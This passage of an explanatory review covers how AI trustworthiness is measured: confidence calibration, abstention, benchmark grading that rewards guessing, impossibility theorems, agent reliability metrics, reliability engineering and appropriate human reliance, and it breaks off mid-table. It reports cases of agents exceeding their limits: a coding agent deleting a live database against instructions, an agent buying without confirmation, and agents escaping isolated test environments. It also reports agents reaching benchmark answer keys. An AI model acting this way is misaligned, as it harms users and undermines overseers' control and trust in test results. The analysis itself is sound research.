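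Michael and colleagues did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using six sets of questions and an analysis plan registered in advance. Average confidence was 88%, while 79% of the answers were right. The models showed the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have long known in people. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. A simple explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. For example, if accuracy falls from 95% to 60% while confidence falls from 90% to 80%, a model goes from underconfident to overconfident.

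They also built a test, LifeEval, in which the true probability of success is known for each question. The model gets a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables provide the actual probability. Researchers usually have to compare stated confidence with a success rate over many cases, but here they can compare it with p(*x*, *c*) directly. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%.

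LifeEval also measures knowledge separately from calibration. Five models marketed as reasoning models and six ordinary chat models guessed about equally well, with average scores of 54.2% and 52.8%. But the reasoning models' calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence grows with difficulty. On their scale, a model that guesses well but ignores difficulty when stating its confidence would score about 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.092.

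ConfidenceBench tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. It was right 55% of the time, but its stated confidence, which was mostly near 25% or between 80% and 100%, had little relation to whether the answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. One human volunteer, with a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105.

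ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The comparison they cite is weak evidence for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score to three decimal places, and the Brier score does not measure calibration alone. The volunteer had the lowest calibration error of all, 0.053. Two other models support the conclusion better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but their calibration errors were 0.096 and 0.198.

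Small models do worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters give nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their confidence scores, like System 1's, barely help the user decide which answers to trust, and are also badly calibrated.

The missing information may still exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind the confidence they state. The paper's method reads the accuracy signal and adjusts the stated confidence to match, which substantially lowers the calibration error. This requires access to the model's internals, so a supplier could do it but most customers could not.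 Stated confidence on a quiz may also be a poor guide to longer tasks. Researchers who test AI agents measure calibration separately, as one component of reliability.

### Declining to answer

A system with informative confidence scores can also withhold its doubtful answers. This is called selective answering, and it trades coverage, the share of cases answered, for a lower error rate among the answers given. Suppose a perfectly calibrated diagnostic model gives 50 answers at 98% confidence, 30 at 80% and 20 at 35%. Then 49, 24 and 7 of them are right, or 80 in total. The table shows three policies, scored at 1 for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

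| Answer only if confidence is | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 100 | 20 | 20% | −100 |
| Above 50% | 80 | 7 | 8.75% | +10 |
| Above 90% | 50 | 1 | 2% | +40 |

The model is the same in each row, but its error rate can be 20% or 2%, depending on how many cases the hospital is willing to hand to someone else. An error rate is nearly meaningless without the coverage, since any system can reach zero errors by never answering. The quality of the trade-off between the two depends on discrimination. System 1 can only answer with a 20% error rate or not answer at all, whereas System 2 can answer 80 cases without error.

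Abstention also makes it harder to define trustworthiness as the probability of a desired output, because someone has to decide whether "I don't know" counts as one. If it counts as a failure, a system that abstains when unsure scores no better than one that guesses, but a system that never answers would get a perfect score if abstaining counted as a success. The obvious solution is to give abstention a value between the two.

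### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and their co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that this is one reason models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, then answering with any chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, which is higher than 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gave partial credit.

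Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. For a chosen threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A threshold of 0.75, for example, means a penalty of 3. This applies the decision rule *p* > L/(G + L) with G = 1 and L equal to the penalty, so answering has a positive expected score only when *p* > *t*. A tester can also check calibration without asking the model for percentages, by varying the penalty and seeing whether the model abstains when its chance of being right is below each threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

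Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple safeguard to four models, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected it. But when the researchers subtracted a point for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. These scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to about 14 per 100 questions, while its right answers fell by seven.

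When the instructions stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. In that case, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

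The claim that ordinary grading rewards guessing follows from simple arithmetic. It is less certain how far grading explains the behaviour of current models, because the experiment changed the instructions and the scoring but not the training. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary tests are more realistic, since few users state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers such as "probably in the autumn".

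Kalai and colleagues' explanation covers pretraining as well as grading. In pretraining, calibration can conflict with truth. Calibration here refers to the probabilities with which the model produces texts, not to any confidence it states. If a model has learned the statistics of its training text well but has no information about a certain person's birthday, and it produces dates in proportion to their probability, it will name a wrong date about 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, such a model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

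The result applies to models that have been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. An extreme example is a program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

### Always correct or "I don't know"

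*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) uses that program's behaviour to define trustworthiness. An AI is trustworthy if, for every input in a given class, it either outputs "I don't know" or gives an answer within a fixed tolerance of a correct solution. The tolerance is needed because some solutions are numbers that no computer can write out in full. In the notation used so far, p(*x*, *c*) must be 1 wherever the system answers.

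Under this definition, a diagnostic model that makes one mistake in a million answers is untrustworthy, but one that never answers is trustworthy because the definition sets no minimum coverage. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers is "not particularly useful", and much of their work concerns how often a trustworthy system can answer.

Their main result, the consistent reasoning paradox, is about equivalent questions phrased in different words. In one example, two treatments deliver a drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second, and the task is to choose a duration for each so that the patient receives a total dose of 1 in the shortest total time. The solution is to use only the faster treatment, or any split if the rates are equal.

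The difficulty arises when the question gives each rate as a program that calculates it to any required precision. The number 1, for instance, could come from a program that prints 1.000… or from one that prints 0.999…. If two rates differ, enough digits will show it, but no finite number of digits can prove that two rates are equal.

If each problem has only one permitted description, an AI can answer every question correctly. It can store the description of the tie and, for every other problem, calculate digits until the rates differ. But if any description is permitted, the tie has infinitely many, and the AI cannot store them all. An AI that must answer every version will be wrong on infinitely many of them, however much time and memory it has. Roughly, the proof constructs a question that contains the AI's code. The programs in the question print equal digits until the AI's answer is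 determined, then make the rates differ so that the answer is wrong.

An AI that is allowed to abstain can avoid this problem. It can calculate digits until a time limit expires, answer if the rates differ, and otherwise output "I don't know". It is never wrong, and with enough time it solves every problem in the class except the tie. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the time limit is necessary, because no AI can determine in advance exactly which questions it will never be able to settle.

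They also prove that no checking program, even a randomized one, can detect the AI's errors with probability above one half on every input. They conclude that an AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers, but this is true only in the worst case. A checker that fails on a few specially constructed questions might still be right 99% of the time on the questions people ask, and 99% confidence would then be well calibrated.

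### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use nearly the same standard to prove that three attractive properties are incompatible. They define them as follows:

- A system is accurate if, on every task, it either answers correctly or abstains.
- A group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proof, on testing or on both, and it may be false.
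- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a task, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's results about the limits of proof and computation. Its simplest version concerns a system A that inspects computer programs and reports whether they eventually stop. A is deterministic and always finishes running. Another program, G, runs A on G itself. G then runs forever if A's output is "stops", and stops at once if A gives any other output.

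If A answered that G stops, G would run forever and A would be wrong. Since A is accurate, it never gives that answer, and so G always stops. People who assume that A is accurate can follow this argument to prove that G stops, but A can never report this. They can therefore solve a task that A cannot. The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may never finish.

The argument depends on trust, because the human proof has a gap without the assumption that A is accurate. The theorem therefore does not rule out a system that is accurate and reasons at a human level, as long as nobody assumes that it is accurate.

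A calibrated system faces a similar limit. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that may answer "stops" for a program on some runs and not on others. They require the frequency of that answer to be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of stopping. They then construct a program that consults the system repeatedly, estimates whether it answers "stops" more than half the time, and does the opposite. The system can remain calibrated only by abstaining every time, even though the program stops with a probability of at least 0.99. Because this requirement applies to every program individually, it is far stricter than a low expected calibration error, which allows errors in different cases to cancel out.

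The theorem matters less in practice than the paper's title suggests. Panigrahy and Sharan describe it as a worst-case result and note that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting tasks. The programs in the proof run the system that is judging them and then contradict its answer, which ordinary software does not do. If a system almost never meets such programs, abstaining on them hardly changes its coverage or its average success. A developer can also train a new version of A that handles G correctly, although an equivalent program will then exist for the new version.

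The contrast with humans is also narrow. The people in the proof succeed because G consults A and not them. A program that asked a particular mathematician for her verdict and then did the opposite would put her in A's position. Likewise, a second AI given the assumption that A is accurate could easily certify G. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. Their definition of human-level reasoning is so demanding that a system that surpassed every human at everything else would fail it because of G alone.

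The larger obstacle to the strict standard is that most questions cannot be settled by proof. In mathematics and some kinds of software, a system can avoid wrong answers by releasing only those with a proof that a separate program has checked, but no such proof exists for a diagnosis from a blurred scan. A diagnostic model held to zero errors would have to abstain on every patient whose diagnosis was in any doubt, so a hospital that wants answers has to choose an error rate it can accept.

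## Reliability as several measures instead of one

A hospital that accepts a model with a 5% error rate still knows little about the errors. The model might fail on the same scans every time or on different ones, fail more often when a doctor words a request differently, or make a few mistakes far worse than the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average success rate hides such differences, and proposes twelve further measures to report alongside it.

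They study AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks step by step, with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. A chatbot's mistake is a wrong answer on a screen, but an agent can act on its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation. They group their measures under four dimensions, which they found to recur in aviation, nuclear power, car making and similar industries:

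- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools break, data formats change or users reword their requests.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Rabanser and colleagues avoid the word "trustworthiness" because in AI it also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Their measures are therefore an alternative to success probability for describing how well a system performs, and do not cover everything people want from it.

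### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, five times each. The steady agent always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Share of tasks solved in all five runs | 0.80 | 0.33 |
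| Share of tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all its runs have the same result and 0 if half of them succeed. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Its chance of solving a task five times out of five, called pass^5, is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and its chance of solving it at least once in five runs, called pass@5, is 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997.

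The two agents are extreme cases. An agent with average success S has the lowest possible outcome consistency, (2S − 1)², when it is equally likely to fail on every task, as the erratic agent is. The table uses true probabilities, but in a real test with five runs per task, random variation would raise the erratic agent's measured outcome consistency to about 0.49 on average.

Which agent is better depends on the work. If a company knows which two tasks the steady agent cannot do, it can give those to a person and have no errors left. No such list exists for the erratic agent. If the erratic agent decides refunds, two customers with identical claims may get different answers. But the erratic agent is more useful when a success is easy to recognise and a failed attempt does no damage. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run it until the code passes, whereas retries never help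 the steady agent.

For outcomes, the definition of success probability already separates the two agents. The steady agent has *p*(*x*, *c*) = 1 on eight tasks and 0 on two, while the erratic agent has 0.8 on all ten, and averaging hides this difference. Robustness similarly compares success probabilities in different contexts, and predictability compares them with stated confidence. But a tester has to repeat each task to estimate its success probability, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually report a single run. Some of their measures also concern how an agent reached the outcome and what resources it used, which a success probability captures only if the standard for success includes them.

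### The formulas

Consistency covers the agent's actions and use of resources as well as its outcomes. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the refund policy, cancels the flight and pays the refund. On a second run, it checks the policy before it looks up the booking. The two runs contain the same actions equally often, so they score 1 for their mix of actions. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps, so they score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 for order, which an auditor might care about even if the customer does not.

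Resource consistency is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and number of calls. If the standard deviation is half the mean for each resource, the score is about 0.61. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

Each robustness measure is a ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy under the changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1).

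An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75. The ratio compares totals, so an agent that solved a completely different set of tasks after the rewording would still score 1 if the number of successes stayed the same. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence, with calibration and discrimination reported separately. The overall score is then

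reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

Safety has its own score:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × (average severity of violations).

Here P(violation) is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks at least one rule. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a task with several violations takes the severity of its worst one.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its average. They want users to treat safety as a hard constraint that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. Princeton's *Methodology*, which documents the measures, adds that breaking rules differs from performing a task unreliably.

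However, the safety score is an average, so severe violations in 1% of tasks produce the same score of 0.99 as mild ones in 4%. Applying a hard constraint would require counting the severe violations separately.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer. In τ-bench, the agent serves an airline's simulated customers and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state.

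Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that using zero temperature may overestimate reliability, because an agent sometimes needs a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

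To test robustness, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They also made tool calls fail at random and changed formats, for example from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

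In 2025, Alejandro Cuadron and co-authors found faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists wrong answer keys, keys that require the agent to violate the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions, and dates already in the past. The main results therefore use only the 26 sound tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score.

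Such errors distort calibration scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 tasks. Princeton gives the same agent 67.7% and 0.81 on the sound tasks alone.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, reports that agents running GAIA had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and that many found copies on public websites. The researchers removed the answers from the folder and blocked the best-known sites before producing the final results. Without these fixes, an agent that looked up the answer each time could have seemed both capable and perfectly consistent.

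The researchers also corrected a variance calculation in their preprint that had given every task with mixed outcomes a consistency of 0, whether the agent succeeded in one of five runs or in four. The old score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% in early summaries of the study. With the corrected formula, it ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 on GAIA.

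### What the tests found

The table compares an early small model with two recent ones on the 26 airline tasks. The figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the corresponding pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
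| Same mix of actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Same order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resource consistency | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
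| Tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Claude 3 Haiku has nearly the same outcome consistency as GPT-5.5, although it solves about a quarter as many tasks. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, its accuracy is 12.9% and its outcome consistency is 0.84, level with the best agents. Its consistency is high mainly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. At that accuracy, its score could not have been below (2 × 0.129 − 1)² ≈ 0.55, however the successes were distributed. Outcome consistency is therefore only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

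From run to run, agents are more consistent in which actions they take than in the order they take them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order. Its use of resources also varies much more on GAIA than on τ-bench, with a standard deviation of roughly half the mean (a score of 0.61) compared with one sixth (0.84). Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

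On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for coping with broken tools, while GPT-5.2 scores 0.62. But the test may be too easy. Its published pseudocode injects faults into 20% of calls, then retries each affected call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent would encounter a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their faults and format changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

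Rewording hurts performance more, with GAIA scores ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. An airline agent has only a few possible actions, so a slight misunderstanding often does no harm. On GAIA, the same misunderstanding can lead to a different web search and affect every later step. Some of the loss might come from the paraphrases themselves, because GPT-4o could have dropped a detail when rewording the tasks. The study describes an automatic filter that removed very short versions, but no human review.

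Calibration has clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent (79.2%) has the lowest discrimination score (0.57). Its confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are wrong. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.41 is worse than chance, meaning it tended to be more confident when it had failed.

Recent models also break fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench is a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but some of their figures don't fit that description well. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6% of the airline tasks, and those violations had an average severity of 0.6, above the value for "medium". Including safety in the overall score would have raised GPT-5.5's from 0.89 to 0.90.

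The dashboard has no results for models released after May 2026. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study by the data company Toloka, ranks GPT-5.5 first among 18 models. GPT-5.5 solved 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs, and about 60% under the most generous scoring. If that scoring counts a task as solved when any of the five runs succeeds, GPT-5.5 failed mostly on the same tasks each time, which makes it more like the steady agent than the erratic one.

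### Has reliability lagged behind?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy produced only small gains in reliability. Part of the contrast arises because reliability had less room to rise. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but already has a reliability of 0.69 out of 1, so later models could gain at most 0.31.

A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall a new model removes. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had 48% fewer failures than GPT-5.2, and its reliability score was about 41% closer to 1. On GAIA, it had 44% fewer failures, but its reliability rose only from 0.72 to 0.79, which removes about a quarter of the shortfall. Reliability therefore lagged clearly behind success rate on GAIA's open-ended questions, but only slightly on τ-bench's customer service tasks. Princeton describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable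 on GAIA than its predecessors, which does not hold for this version of GPT-5.2, though the study also includes a version that reasons for longer before it answers.

In *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability may still be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, reliability would be perfect within three years. They reject that forecast because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

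### Objections to the twelve measures

Until models are nearly perfect, two of them can have the same accuracy but very different patterns of failure, so they still need separate reliability tests. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence, so one could argue that sufficiently capable models will not need these tests. Rabanser and colleagues accept this logic but consider it irrelevant for now, because agents still fail often on realistic tasks and developers keep building harder ones.

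Consistency matters less as average success rises. An agent with average success S solves at least S⁵ of its tasks in all five runs. At 80% average success that minimum is 0.33, so consistency matters a great deal, but at 99% it is 0.95, so consistency matters much less. According to the essay, reliability stops being a concern for high-stakes, unsupervised work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. The essay expresses doubt that agents built on language models were on course to reach that level.

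High accuracy does not guarantee robustness or safety. An agent that solves every task in a benchmark can still fail when a user words a request differently. It can also complete every booking correctly while skipping the identity check, and nobody will notice the omission until someone impersonates a customer. The objection that separate measures are redundant therefore applies only to consistency and predictability.

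The weights are easier to criticize, because the study doesn't show that a third is the right weight for predictability, and a different weight can change the ranking. On GAIA, an agent that solves 25.7% of the questions has an overall reliability of 0.82, while GPT-5.5, which solves 62.8%, has 0.79. The weaker agent scores higher on consistency (0.80 to 0.61), and GPT-5.5 scores higher on predictability (0.80 to 0.72). GPT-5.5 would rank higher overall if predictability had slightly more than half the weight.

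Rabanser and colleagues call equal weighting a default and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application. They also fixed the list before running the experiments, so they could not choose measures that made progress look slow. These are reasonable answers, but they count against using the overall score to rank agents or describe progress across the industry.

Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool is poor if it produces the same ideas every time, and an agent that can vary its route may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reinterpret a measure that conflicts with their purpose, for example by dropping the measures of an agent's actions when flexibility is useful. But two companies that adapt the profile differently can no longer compare their totals.

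Using one language model to judge another adds a source of error, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They chose this method because it can handle many long transcripts, and they leave human validation to future work. The judge, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and is older than most of the models it assessed. Its instructions label errors rated 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula counts those ratings as medium. A leak of customer details may therefore have half the weight that the "high" label suggests. These problems affect only the safety scores, since accuracy is measured from database records and reference answers.

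Rabanser and colleagues also match their measures to the Replit, Operator and other incidents, and conclude that testing with these measures could have revealed each weakness before release. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not test those systems. A test of whether an agent obeys a "do not delete" instruction would have to include a situation in which the agent is inclined to delete something.

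### What reliability engineers would add

Engineers define reliability as working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the tasks and websites an agent will encounter, and the software around it keeps changing. They therefore offer their measures as a working method until researchers agree on definitions.

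Pan, Hong and Xie argue in their September 2026 review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which it holds, and documented evidence. The evidence is no longer valid when any of those conditions change. After an update to the model, the instructions or a tool, whatever the change affects must be retested. If a system modifies itself, each modification counts as a repair that needs its own test.

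The disagreement is smaller for an agent with a single use than for agents in general. An airline can specify what a correct refund is, which tools its agent may use and which customers it serves, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant cannot specify these things for every user. Rabanser and colleagues also want formal definitions eventually, and expect measurement to help produce them.

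Pan and colleagues keep the four dimensions and add recoverability and governability. Recoverability is how well people or the system can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Possible measures include the average time to detect and repair a failure, and the share of changes that can be undone. If two agents delete the wrong file equally often but only one keeps a backup, that agent is much more recoverable. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time, and whether the system can meet an obligation to delete stored data. Neither dimension has a formula as definite as the one for outcome consistency.

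Pan and colleagues also extend the definition of success to the reasoning behind an answer. They count a correct conclusion as a failure if the written reasoning is invalid or relies on invented premises, as when a diagnostic model correctly identifies a disease but cites a shadow that is not in the scan. They acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be a justification produced afterwards rather than the process that led to the answer. They also count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains. Unless the system must give a minimum number of answers, this rule again favours one that never answers.

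To find the causes of failures, the review sorts them into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the wider network and its governance. One incident can involve all four. In recent cybersecurity tests, agents meant to stay inside an isolated environment reached real systems. According to the review, the agents found a way out (a component failure), kept going past the intended boundary (a loop failure), and affected systems they had no permission to touch (a conduct failure). The people running the tests also supervised the environment too weakly (a governance failure). A success rate for the assigned task would not measure any of these failures, and the agents might even have completed the task.

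Pan and colleagues particularly emphasize exposure, the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. They illustrate it by counting how often self-driving test cars left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars did so 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. But Waymo's cars had driven about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000, so Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high.

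A company could easily claim progress too early from the same data. Events per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than a simple model assumes. After allowing for that variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change. Leaving autonomous mode is also an imperfect measure of failure, because it is not a crash, and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over.

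For agents, the equivalent of mileage might be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Collections of AI incidents seldom record either, so they can show what kinds of failure happen but not how often. The review found no public repository that records agents' failures in ordinary use along with how much the agents were used and their software versions. The review's case studies cover cars and image classifiers, so its proposals for agents are still a plan for collecting evidence.

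Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use to tasks where a person confirms the result. Rabanser and colleagues set a lower standard for assistants whose work someone reviews than for agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant if the reviewer notices the failures.

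## Appropriate reliance: whether people follow the system when they should

Some researchers measure an AI system and its reviewers together, because whether a reviewer notices the system's failures depends on both. They study appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the system's output when that is the better choice and use their own judgment when it is not. A diagnostic model that is right on 95 scans in 100 does little good if doctors dispute its correct answers and accept the five wrong ones.

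### Matching trust to capability

This approach grew out of research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. Researchers call relying too heavily on a machine misuse, and rejecting a capable one disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this research and describes examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

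Lee and See argue that both happen partly because people's trust does not match what the machine can do. A diagram in their review labels the machine's capability "trustworthiness". They describe the match in three terms:

- Calibration is how closely a person's trust corresponds to the capability. The term works as it does for a system's stated confidence, except that the estimate is the user's.
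- Resolution is how much trust changes when the capability changes. If a model is right on every clear scan and on 75% of blurred ones, a doctor who expects 92% and 90% has poor resolution.
- Specificity is whether trust tracks particular functions and moments. A doctor with high specificity might trust the model to find tumours but not fractures, and trust it less on a day when the scanner is faulty.

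Trust affects how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but be too busy to switch it on, or may trust her own skill more. Later researchers have therefore measured what people do with a system's advice rather than inferring it from their attitude.

### Counting what people do with advice

In most of these experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this design. It allows several simple measures:

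- The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's.
- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
- The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is |final − first| / |advice − first|. If a doctor measures a tumour at 20 mm, the model's figure is 30 mm and the doctor settles on 26 mm, the weight is 6/10 = 0.6.

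*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that, unlike those above, take into account whether the advice was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the AI's advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the advice is wrong.

Suppose that doctors and a diagnostic model each judge whether 100 scans show a disease. Both are right on 50 scans, only the doctors on 10, only the model on 30, and neither on 10. Without the model, the doctors would be right on 60 scans, and the model would be right on 80 without the doctors. The table compares hasty doctors with careful ones. Both groups keep their answer when the model agrees with it.

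| | Hasty doctors | Careful doctors |
|---|---|---|
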